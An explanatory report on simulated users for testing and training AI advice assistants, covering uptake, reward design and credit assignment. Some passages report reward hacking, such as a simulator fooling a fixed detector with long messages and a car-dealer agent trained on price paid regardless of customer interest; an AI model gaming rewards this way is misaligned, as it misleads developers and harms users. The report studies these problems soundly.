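# Simulated users for evaluating and training multi-turn advice

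## What is a simulated user, and why use one to judge advice?

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Sometimes it also simulates what the user does afterwards, or rates the assistant as the user would. Researchers use simulated users to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them, because studying real people is slow and expensive. The method developed around tasks with a clear end, such as booking a flight. Advice is harder to judge because its value depends on what the person does after the conversation.

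A nurse has a job offer in another city and asks an assistant whether to accept. The assistant asks how long her savings would last. She replies that they would last two months and adds that her mother is ill. The assistant advises her to ask for a later start date before she answers. She thinks it over for a weekend, decides not to risk asking, and accepts the offer as is. By spring she likes the work and spends every second weekend on a train.

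A simulation can replace her whole side of this story. A model can write her messages, choose what she does on Monday, describe her spring and grade the assistant. The assistant still writes its own messages, since it is being tested. The spring is the oddest replacement because nobody lives through it. A model writes a plausible account of how things went, and the researchers treat that account as the result.

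In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes, then asked them two to three weeks later what they had done and how they felt. This is good evidence by the field's standards, but it covers only one conversation per person and relies on self-reports.

### Four jobs

The nurse's story holds four separate jobs for a simulator:

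1. Write the user's next message.
2. Choose an action. With advice, this means ignoring it, following part of it or following all of it, and the name for that choice here is uptake.
3. Experience an outcome, in the sense of producing an account of what the action led to.
4. Rate the assistant.

A simulator's skill at one job is poor evidence of its skill at another. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, then put language models in the same role. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the people, with separate scores for its writing and its ratings. Among the 16 simulators in their main results, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, came closest to the human ratings (78.3) but furthest from the human style of writing (22.1). Qwen3-235B, a large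 Chinese model, had the most human style (60.8) but the second-lowest score for reacting to the assistant's mistakes as people did. Neither result measures performance at the second and third jobs, so a model that writes exactly like the nurse could still ask for the later start date every time.

### What a piece of advice is worth

Uptake matters because advice does nothing by itself. Its expected value is an average over the things people might do with it:

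**expected value of advice = sum, over all responses, of (probability of the response × value of the outcome)**

The sum is simpler if we assume that people either follow a piece of advice completely or ignore it, and measure value as improvement over what they would have done anyway. Ignoring the advice is then worth zero, so only the term for following it remains.

| | Value to someone who follows it | Real uptake | Real expected value | Simulated uptake | Simulated expected value |
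|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Advice B | 6 | 70% | 4.2 | 85% | 5.1 |

B helps people more, but a developer who trusted the simulator would choose A, which would leave people 1.2 points worse off on average.

The simulated users are too obedient, but that alone would not have reversed the ranking. A beats B whenever its uptake is more than 60% of B's. That ratio is 43% among real people and 94% among simulated users. A simulator that raised both real uptake rates by a third, to 40% and 93%, would overstate how often people take advice but still rank B above A. The ranking reversed because the simulator lost the difference between advice that people take and advice that they don't.

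The result also depends on scoring ignored advice as zero. If 10 and 6 were raw outcomes, and people who ignored the advice got 5 anyway, A would win after all, by 6.5 to 5.7. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) includes this baseline in its model, where a person follows the recommendation with some probability, called the adherence level, and otherwise acts as they usually would. Low adherence is realistic. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time.

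Their model also shows that advice followed only some of the time can be worse than none. In a five-state example, the recommended route is slightly better than the habitual one, but it passes through a state where the person habitually makes a bad move. They suggest thinking of a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. When each later step counts half as much as the one before, a doctor who always follows the recommendation gains a little, while one who follows it sometimes, but less than 95% of the time, does worse than with no recommendation. Testing with a simulated doctor who always follows advice would never reveal this problem. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also models the probability that a person follows or rejects advice, and it lets the machine withhold advice when the moment is wrong.

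### How a simulated test runs

This report uses several terms from machine learning. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers steer it with written instructions called a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. The system's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation. For an assistant, the policy is how likely it is to give each possible reply to the conversation so far. A judge model is a language model that scores a conversation or a reply against written criteria.

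*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks in which the parts of a simulated test are easy to see. Each task starts from a scenario. In one, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both figures. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her replies very short. The assistant can't see the scenario. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders, and it has to learn the rest by talking to her.

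The two models take turns until the simulated user writes a fixed stop signal or the assistant has taken 30 actions. A program then compares the shop's database with its only correct final state and searches the assistant's messages for the two amounts. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

This scoring method is quick and objective, but it misses some mistakes. An assistant that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm still scores 1, even though the shop's rules require confirmation. Flaws in the scenario can also cause failures. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four of them to typos or ambiguities in the simulated user's instructions.

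Advice leaves no database record to check, so tests of it rely on judge models. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe a procedure that suits open-ended conversation. A model reads a real chatbot conversation and extracts a short statement of what the user wants. The simulated user receives this statement, but the assistant never sees it. The conversation ends when the simulated user signals the end or after five exchanges, a limit that 91% of the real conversations in their collection fit within. Two judge models then read the whole conversation and the hidden statement, each gives a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.

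The stopping rule is small but important, because a user who gives up early never hears the advice. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend things in conversation, includes a simulator with a separate prompt for deciding whether to continue or stop.

Suh and colleagues also explain that, in training, the assistant chooses a reply and the simulated user's reaction determines which situation the assistant faces next. The simulator therefore controls what the assistant can practise. If every simulated nurse mentions her mother in the first message, the assistant gets no practice in asking.

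### Reasons to simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is that they cost less than human participants. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* cost 23 cents per task in 2024, while *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes studies with people as "costly, time-consuming, and hard to reproduce". For advice, delay matters at least as much as cost. Luettgau and colleagues had to wait weeks for their follow-up, whereas a simulation can skip ahead three weeks in a second.

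A simulated user can also start the same task fresh many times, which a human volunteer can't. Yao and colleagues repeated tasks this way to measure how often an assistant succeeded every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

Simulation also avoids exposing people to the assistant's mistakes. This matters most early in training, when mistakes are common. Luettgau and colleagues filtered every message for harmful advice before participants saw it, even though they used a finished commercial model. They estimate that without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

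### From flight booking to language models

The same reasons drove researchers to build the first statistical simulators for spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights. Designers used to write a system's dialogue strategy by hand and try out a few versions on volunteers. Researchers hoped reinforcement learning would find better strategies automatically, but it needed far more conversations than anyone had recorded. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how to get around this shortage by training a model of the user on existing recordings, then letting the dialogue system practise on the model for as long as it needs.

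The approach has been traced to work that Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini published in 1997. Their simulator was a bigram model, which picks the user's next act based only on what the system has just said. Most of these early simulators worked with acts rather than sentences, so "I want to go to London" was coded as "gives destination: London". With no memory and no goal, the bigram user could say that it was flying from New York and, one question later, to New York. Later designs fixed this gradually. Levin's group allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer, Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal, and Pietquin added a simple memory.

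Schatzmann and colleagues pointed out that a fixed goal was itself a simplification. A caller may start with a vague wish for a cheap Christmas flight and settle the details during the call, or give up the window seat after hearing the price. People who ask for advice also often start with vague goals or change them as they talk.

The first clear warning about training on simulators came in 2005, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulators from 697 recorded dialogues (a bigram model, Levin's model and Pietquin's model) and trained a booking policy against each one for 100,000 rounds. The policy trained on the bigram user scored about 130 points when tested on that same user, against 108 for the best of four hand-written systems. On Pietquin's more elaborate user, it scored 63. The policies had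 also learned to ask for everything at once, because none of the simulated users responded badly to this. In a sample dialogue from the 2006 survey, the system asks for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat in a single turn, and the simulated user supplies all six.

Agenda-based simulators followed in 2007. They keep the user's remaining goals in a stack and work through it using hand-written rules. *MUSE* (2026) notes that these rules are laborious to write and transfer poorly to new subjects. In the 2010s, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues reduced the labour, but they needed a lot of data, and *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that their behaviour was harder to interpret.

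With language models, developers no longer need the rules or the recordings, and the simulated user writes whole sentences instead of coded acts. A developer can now describe the nurse in a paragraph and have a model play her a minute later, or train a model on real users' messages, as in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025).

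## How is a simulated user built?

Developers can build a simulated user from a prompt alone, without any human data. They can also add a real person's opening message, a description of a particular person, or training on hundreds of thousands of real chats. More human data generally makes the simulated user write more like a person, but it may still leave out half of what it was supposed to ask. None of the data covers what people did after they closed the chat.

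### Prompting an assistant to play the user

A role-playing simulator is a general assistant model prompted to act as a user. The prompt in *Flipping the Dialogue* is typical. It casts the model as a human user of an AI system, gives it a hidden goal, and lists habits to copy: users make typos, punctuate loosely and "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort". The model must spread its information over several messages, avoid overdoing any of these behaviors, and write a stop signal once it has achieved its goal.

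Models follow such instructions only superficially. Developers train them at length to be helpful and complete assistants, and a paragraph of instructions doesn't undo that training. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o offered one 61% of the time, though someone who has just asked a question presumably doesn't know the answer. It also almost never ended a conversation, and it beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six tests.

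An easy improvement is to start each practice conversation with a real user's first message and let the simulator write the rest, as Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) did in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Human text probably helps most in the opening message, because *Flipping the Dialogue* found that prompted models predict real users worst there. However, a developer using this method can simulate only problems that somebody has already brought to a chatbot.

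Persona descriptions make simulated users differ from one another. A developer can invent these descriptions or derive them from what a person has written. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, had a small Claude model summarise up to 20 of a person's earliest posts into a profile with likely demographics, interests and examples of how the person communicates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tried a similar summary with and without the person's raw messages. Removing the messages left the simulator's replies about as hard to tell from the person's own, but less similar in content. A persona seems to convey how someone writes better than what they think. This is a problem for simulating advice conversations, because whether the nurse asks for a later start date depends almost entirely on what she thinks.

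### Training on the user's half of real chats

A fine-tuned simulator learns from the messages themselves. The main example is UserLM-8b, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Chatbot developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's reply to a user. The researchers turned this around:

1. They took 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates. One template alone appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. They trained on 343,951 of the rest and kept other people's chats for testing.
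2. GPT-4o read each conversation and summed up the user's intent in a sentence, without details.
3. They cut each conversation into examples. The model had to predict the first message from the intent, every later message from the intent and the chat so far, and a stop signal after the assistant's last reply. This made about 1.05 million examples.
4. They adjusted the model to make the real messages more probable.

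In symbols, the last step minimises a loss summed over all the examples:

**loss = − sum of log P(next user message | intent, conversation so far)**

The intent is deliberately vague. A developer needs some intent to steer the simulator towards a task, but if the intent is fully detailed, the simulator just repeats it. The starting model also matters. The researchers used a base model, which hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. When they started from the assistant version instead, an AI-text detector's confidence that a human wrote the result fell from 80% to 57%.

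UserLM-8b predicted real users far better than its rivals. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words (or word pieces) that a model is choosing between. On PRISM, a separate collection of chats, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, while the assistant version of the same base model had 36.3. The researchers then ran six tests of behaviour:

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
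|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied openings | Variety of words across first messages, % | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Own wording | Word overlap with the intent, % (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Knowing when to stop | Match with real endings, 0–100 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Naturalness | Detector's confidence that a human wrote it, % | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying the user | Doesn't answer its own question, % | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
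| Sticking to the intent | Turns down an offer of help with something else, % | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The last test has no human score for comparison, and it's doubtful that a higher score is better for advice. The assistant in the test says it can't answer and suggests another subject, so it makes sense for the simulated user to persist with its question. But good advice sometimes redirects people, like the suggestion that the nurse ask for a later start date. A simulator that has learned to stick to its original question could dismiss such advice too quickly.

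To test how the choice of simulator affects results, the researchers had each simulator bring 65 maths and programming problems to GPT-4o, the assistant, ten times per problem. The assistant solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how well the assistant performs with real users.

Part of the drop probably occurred because the simulated user left out information the assistant needed. The assistant's score fell from 85% to 46% in maths but only from 70% to 63% in programming. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8b passed on 77% of the pieces, against 97% for GPT-4o. Real users leave things out too, but nobody gave them these problems, so the right amount of omission is unknown. The researchers also blocked UserLM-8b's stop signal and discarded any message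 over 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. These restrictions partly explain why the information came out slowly.

### Sounding natural and staying on task

People naturally leave things out of their messages, but in a test such an omission is a fault. A fine-tuned simulator learns what people tend to write next, but many plausible next messages don't advance the user's goal. An assistant model prompted to play the user treats the goal as an instruction, works through it in tidy sentences that hardly anyone would type, and reveals too much early. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that real users revealed 56% of their goal in the first message, while two prompted models revealed 70% to 77%.

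A comparison of many simulators used 2,000 goals, each made up of one to seven subgoals, and three detectors that classified whether messages came from a real user. GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, covered 80% of the subgoals, but only 10% of its conversations passed as real with at least one detector. UserLM-8b covered 64% of the subgoals, and half of its conversations passed with at least one detector. Although assistant models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, they apparently haven't become better at passing for users.

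Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to do both. They fine-tuned a model on WildChat, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

**reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)**

- Quality is 1, or 0 if the simulator copies its goal word for word, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's replies.
- Coverage is the share of subgoals that the simulator gets across, according to a judge model.
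- Naturalness is 1 if a detector thinks the messages are more likely real than simulated, and otherwise 0.
- Termination is 0.2 for stopping after all the subgoals have come up, −0.2 for stopping too early and 0 for never stopping.

The training method, GRPO, has the simulator play the same situation several times and makes the choices in its above-average attempts more likely. Suppose the nurse has four subgoals. A simulated nurse who lists all four in one polished paragraph and then leaves scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. One who chats convincingly about the new city, covers only one subgoal and leaves scores 0.25 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.05. One who covers all four in believable messages scores 2.2.

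Adding up the parts of the reward doesn't prevent all cheating. A simulator can get full coverage by paraphrasing its list of subgoals, so Gul and colleagues gave it a vaguer description of the goal than the judge model used. Naturalness was harder to protect. When they trained against a fixed detector, the simulator was earning the full naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in much shorter conversations, which happened to fool that detector. Only 11% of the resulting conversations fooled any detector in the final tests. Training with no naturalness reward did better, at 42%. Retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations raised the figure to 72%.

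Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, comes to an end, covers at least 80% of the subgoals, and at least one of the three detectors classifies it as human. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released by others and 80.2% for real conversations. With seven subgoals, UserLM-2.0's rate was only 12.6%. Someone weighing a job, their savings and a sick parent may well have that many subgoals.

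Fooling one detector out of three is also a lenient standard. The strictest detectors were each trained on a single simulator. On average, they gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9% chance of being real, down from 25% for the same model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning kept the simulator on task but, by that measure, made it easier to recognise.

### Replies that one person could have written

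UserLM-2.0 imitates users in general, while Turing-RL, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains a simulator to imitate a specific person. Earlier methods reward a simulator for matching what the person actually said, but the same person could have said many other things. Turing-RL therefore rewards any reply that passes for the person's own.

At a given point in a real conversation, the simulator writes four candidate replies. A large judge model reads the person's earlier messages and compares each candidate with the real reply, without knowing which is which. The result is a score from 1, when the judge is sure that the person wrote the real reply, to 7, when it is sure that the person wrote the simulated one. Then:

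**reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6**

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell, and earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues set this cap because a reply that looks much more like the person than the person's own words is suspicious, and the simulator learned to produce such replies in early experiments.

Another simulator, trained to match the content of the real reply, did so better than one that was only fine-tuned, but it was hardly any harder for the judge to spot. The Turing-RL simulator matched the content about equally well and was harder to spot. In the chat data, human judges picked its reply over the real one 57% of the time, which is slightly too good by the logic of the cap. The weakness of Turing-RL is its dependence on the judge. If the judge relies on a stereotype of how nurses write, for example, the simulator will learn that stereotype.

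### What the user is thinking

Wu and colleagues argue that training a simulated user on wording alone misses what people think and intend. A nurse who writes "ok thanks" may be about to phone the hospital or may have already dismissed the advice. A model that sees many angry comments with emojis learns to use emojis. In the paper's tests, fine-tuned simulators copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side of the argument.

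The HumanLM simulator is trained to infer the state behind a person's message. That state consists of belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication, which includes whether someone asks or asserts. In each round of training, the simulator describes one of the six, for instance "reluctant to negotiate" as the stance, and a judge model scores how well the description fits what the person went on to write. Separate scores matter because a single score for the whole reply wouldn't show whether the stance or the emotion was wrong. The simulator also earns rewards for complete replies, and in use it reasons about the person's state before it writes.

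Across six kinds of text, including book reviews, political comments and emails, HumanLM's replies agreed with real users' replies 16.3% better than the best alternative's did. On chats with an assistant, the gain was only 4.3%, from 5.8 to 6.1 on a scale of 100. One reason may be that the chat logs didn't reliably identify users, so the simulator had no user profiles for the chats.

A judge model can be wrong when it infers a person's stance from a message. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used data in which people reported their own thoughts. They first trained models on 21.2 million user messages and similar examples from 62 collections. Then they fine-tuned them on 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a dataset whose participants reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The resulting simulator writes a private thought and then a message,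 and the assistant receives only the message.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once, each with its own scoring rule. Most came from a collection that tests how well models simulate people in settings such as conversation, social situations and role play. Phan and colleagues added one task, on difficult users. Telling a model to be difficult tends to produce a caricature, so they had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for behaviors that make real users hard to help, and ended up with 13. The most common by far was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never mentioned. For example, the nurse might reject every plan that takes her far from her mother without saying that distance is the reason. Other behaviors included adding requirements late, not answering the assistant's questions and dropping the subject halfway.

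For this task, the simulator plays a customer who shows one of the 13 behaviours, or none in a third of cases, and a judge model scores the conversation:

**reward = (2 × behaviour shown + 1.5 × timing + 1 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5**

The reward halves if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency with the facts of the scenario makes up a tenth of the reward, so a simulated customer could contradict its own records and still receive 90% of the maximum.

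Phan and colleagues then trained an assistant with MIMESIS as its simulated user. In eight test environments, three of them absent from training, it averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for an assistant trained with GPT-5.5 as its user. It also scored higher with each of nine test users. Adding a coach model during training raised the average to 31.1. After each reply, the coach read the simulated user's private thought and next message and wrote a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the assistant then reread the reply alongside the note, and training gave extra weight to the words that the note made more likely. The gains carried over to unfamiliar simulators, but all nine test users were language models, so whether the gains carry over to people is an open question.

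Naous and colleagues go a step further and have the simulator grade the assistant as it goes along. Before every message except the first, it writes a private thought, says whether the assistant followed instructions, gives a rating from 1 to 5, classes its reaction as critique, praise or neutral, and sums up any feedback in a few words. The message then depends on the evaluation:

**P(evaluation, message | conversation) = P(evaluation | conversation) × P(message | evaluation, conversation)**

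The simulator learned this from 238,636 evaluations that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote for WildChat conversations. Only 14% of the users' reactions counted as critique and 1% as praise. The other 85% were neutral and gave little sign of whether the user was satisfied, so Gemini mostly had to guess. There was again a trade-off, because a version that produced only the rating was best at criticising the assistant when real users did, but its messages were the least natural.

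The ratings can replace the judge model in training. A small assistant trained on them met 41.4% of the requirements in a separate test, up from 28.8% before training. Training with an outside judge and the same simulator took more than twice as much computation, and the assistant then met 41.1%, a difference well within the noise.

### What the logs leave out

All of these simulators depend on records of what people typed, though the records differ in who was typing and to whom. A language model fills in much of what the records leave out.

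| Simulator | Whose messages | Written to | What a model filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b, from *Flipping the Dialogue* | WildChat users | ChatGPT | The intent |
| UserLM-2.0, from Gul and colleagues | WildChat users who sent at least two messages | ChatGPT | The intent and subgoals |
| Turing-RL, from Wang and colleagues | 1,288 PRISM participants and 1,282 Reddit users | Various assistants, or other people | The persona and the reasoning behind each reply |
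| HumanLM, from Wu and colleagues | About 26,000 people, mostly on public websites | Mostly other people | The profile and inner state |
| MIMESIS, from Phan and colleagues | People in 62 collections, plus ThoughtTrace participants | Various assistants | The list of difficult behaviours |
| Latent feedback, from Naous and colleagues | WildChat users | ChatGPT | The intent, thoughts and ratings |

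WildChat users chose to talk to a chatbot, so they aren't a representative sample of people who need advice. Cleaning the data narrows the group further. Gul and colleagues kept 199,249 of about 3.2 million conversations. They dropped every conversation in which the user sent only one message, which excludes people who asked for advice, got it and left. They also removed every chat that mentioned any of four video game characters, to exclude one very prolific user.

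The simulator also depends on which assistant is in the logs, because people were reacting to ChatGPT's particular habits. If ChatGPT seldom asked people about their savings, the logs contain few examples of how they respond to such questions. UserLM-2.0 was then trained in conversation with one other assistant, a small Qwen model, and Gul and colleagues tested it with the same model. They name a wider range of assistants as a next step.

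None of the logs record what people did after the chat. UserLM-8b learned to write its stop signal wherever a real user had stopped typing, and UserLM-2.0 earned its 0.2 reward for leaving once it had brought up every subgoal. But people stop typing because the advice settled the matter, because it was useless or because they had to leave. If the nurse's chat were in WildChat, it would end soon after the suggestion about the start date, and it could look the same whether or not she asked on Monday. None of the training rewards depends on whether the user acts on the advice. When a developer asks one of these simulators whether it took the advice, the answer comes from whatever the model learned about people elsewhere.

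## How does a simulated conversation become a reward?

An assistant writes one reply at a time, so training has to score each reply. Scoring each reply on its own, as soon as the assistant writes it, is the simplest method but a mistake for advice, because it rewards the assistant for answering before it knows enough to answer well.

Suppose the nurse opens by asking whether she should take a job in another city. One reply gives the arguments on both sides and recommends accepting. Another asks how long her savings would last. Somebody who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the recommendation, because it looks complete and the question hasn't helped the nurse yet.

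Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between candidate replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this practice is why assistants tend to guess what a vague request means instead of asking. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) add that a rater can hardly judge a question without seeing how the user answers it and what the assistant does with the answer. With a simulated user, developers can generate those later turns in seconds.

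### Looking one exchange ahead

Zhang and colleagues looked ahead by a single exchange. They worked with short factual questions that people can read in more than one way. In their main example, the right answer depends on what the user means by "football". Their method has four steps:

1. The assistant writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Human annotators have already listed the correct answers under different readings. For each of these, a simulated user who wants that answer responds to every clarifying question, and the assistant then answers.
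3. Each candidate's score is the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring candidate in each pair more likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of replies labelled "chosen" and "rejected". It minimises this loss:

**loss = − log σ( β × [ log(P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected)) ] )**

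P_old is the probability the assistant assigned to a reply before this training, and P_new is the probability it assigns now. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the assistant stays to its old behaviour. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The researchers scored assistants from 0 to 100 on how well their answers matched the ones users wanted. With Llama 3, Meta's open model, an assistant that always answered directly scored 24.8, and one that had learned from examples to ask first scored 31.5. Ranking the second assistant's questions with an ordinary reward model, trained on judgments of single replies, gave a score of 30.9. Ranking them by how the conversation went afterwards raised the score to 36.5. A version that could choose between asking and answering asked 57% of the time and scored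 29.1.

Some of the gain may come from the simulated user rather than from clarification. Scores rose from 31.2 for direct answers to 42.9 even on questions with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user sees the correct answer before it responds, so it can give hints. The researchers threw out responses that contained the answer, but a response can narrow down the possibilities without containing it. The nurse couldn't give such hints, because she doesn't know whether she will like the job.

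Apart from the tie rule, the scoring in step 3 also doesn't penalize questions, so a question that helps one extra user wins however much it annoys the others.

### Which reply earned the result?

Real advice takes more than one exchange. The assistant might ask the nurse about her savings, lecture her on house prices, ask about her family, and then suggest the later start date. If a judge model gives the whole conversation a score of 0.8, the lecture presumably deserves little of the credit. Working out how much each reply contributed to the final result is called the credit-assignment problem.

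One option is to give the whole conversation a single score, as Suh and colleagues did when training with GRPO. Every reply in an above-average conversation then becomes more likely, including any that lecture the user. This error shrinks over many conversations, since some good ones will have no lecture, but learning this way is slow.

Trying several replies at every turn and continuing the conversation from each would be more precise. *MICA* (2026), which deals with emotional support, notes that the number of conversations then grows exponentially. Two replies at each of five turns produce 32 conversations, and three produce 243.

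Shani and colleagues avoided this branching with a value model. They sampled two whole conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimated how likely one was to be better than the other. The value model used the conversation up to a given turn to predict how well the finished conversation would compare. When a conversation went better after a reply than the value model had predicted, training made such replies more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

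They tested this on a simulated teacher and student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher has to discover. For comparison, they trained another teacher by asking the judge to choose between two replies at the same point, with an instruction to consider the effect on the whole conversation. The judge apparently couldn't predict that effect very well. The training methods were otherwise similar, and the teacher trained on whole conversations won 55% of comparisons against the other teacher using a small model and 82% using a larger one. Their full method, which keeps comparing the teacher with its own current conversations, did better still. However, Google's Gemini Ultra both supplied the preferences for training and judged the results, so these figures measure how well the teachers learned to produce conversations Gemini would choose.

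The same study included a simulated car dealer whose reward was the price the customer paid. Credit assignment worked there too, since it identifies the replies that raise the score whether or not the score is related to the user's interests.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the branching but limits it to one turn at a time. In its method, REFUEL, the current assistant talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The assistant then writes two replies, and the simulated conversation continues to the end from each one. A reward model scores both complete conversations. They are identical before the chosen turn, so on average the difference in score is due to the choice of reply, though any single pair can still differ by luck.

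The update tries to make this equation true:

**log(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) − log(P_new(B) / P_old(B)) = η × (score after A − score after B)**

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If A leads to a reward of 0.6, B leads to 0.5 and η is 1, the odds of choosing A over B should rise by a factor of e^0.1, or about 11%. DPO would use only the fact that A scored higher, while REFUEL also uses the size of the difference.

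It also matters that the current assistant plays the earlier turns. An assistant trained on old transcripts learns to continue conversations that another model started, but once deployed it has to continue its own. Gao and colleagues tested assistants in five-turn conversations, with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated user and GPT-4 as the judge. At the fifth turn, assistants trained only on the last turn of recorded conversations won between 42% and 49% of comparisons with the untrained model, so the training had, if anything, made them worse. The REFUEL assistant won 59%. When the much larger Llama 3.1 70B was tested as an assistant, its win rate fell from 70% at the first turn to 55% at the fifth. With only 500 test conversations, REFUEL's lead over the larger model at the fifth turn could be chance.

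### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, introduced, brings these ideas together in one score. It asks how good the whole conversation is likely to be if the assistant gives a particular reply now:

**multiturn-aware reward of a reply = average score of the whole conversation, over simulated continuations from that reply**

Each simulated continuation is a rollout. The score of a conversation has three parts:

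**score = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score**

- The task score compares the final result with a reference solution. For a maths problem it is whether the answer is right, and for a document it is how closely the text resembles a target article.
- The token penalty makes long conversations costly. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and λ is the price of each one.
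- The judge's score, from 0 to 1, covers the experience of the conversation, mainly how interactive the assistant was.

In the programming and maths settings, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its limit of 1 at 2,000 tokens and further text adds no penalty. The judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. A question can therefore raise the reward twice, once if it leads to a better result and once because the assistant asked it.

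The task score is harder to apply to advice. Nobody has a reference solution for the nurse's decision, so the score would have to be based on what happened after the conversation.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so CollabLLM simulates only a fixed number of turns ahead, called the window. The main experiments used a window of two turns and three rollouts for each candidate reply.

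Take the nurse's opening question again. The assistant can advise her immediately or ask about her savings, and the simulation continues each option three times:

| Reply | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clarifying question | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In two of the rollouts after the question, the nurse answers it and gets advice that fits her situation. In the third, she loses patience and leaves. Asking the question still has the higher average reward, so training makes the model more likely to ask it.

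Suppose the simulated nurse is less patient and leaves in the second rollout as well. The question's scores become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.43, so training now favours immediate advice, even though the assistant, the judge and the quality of the eventual advice haven't changed. If asking the question scores 0.75 when she answers and 0.3 when she leaves, it beats immediate advice only when she leaves less than 56% of the time.

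Three rollouts are also a small sample. If the nurse really leaves a third of the time, she will leave in at least two of the three rollouts 26% of the time, and the assistant will learn the wrong lesson from that example. More rollouts would fix this, but not the error from a simulated user who is more patient than real people, because every extra rollout would contain the same error.

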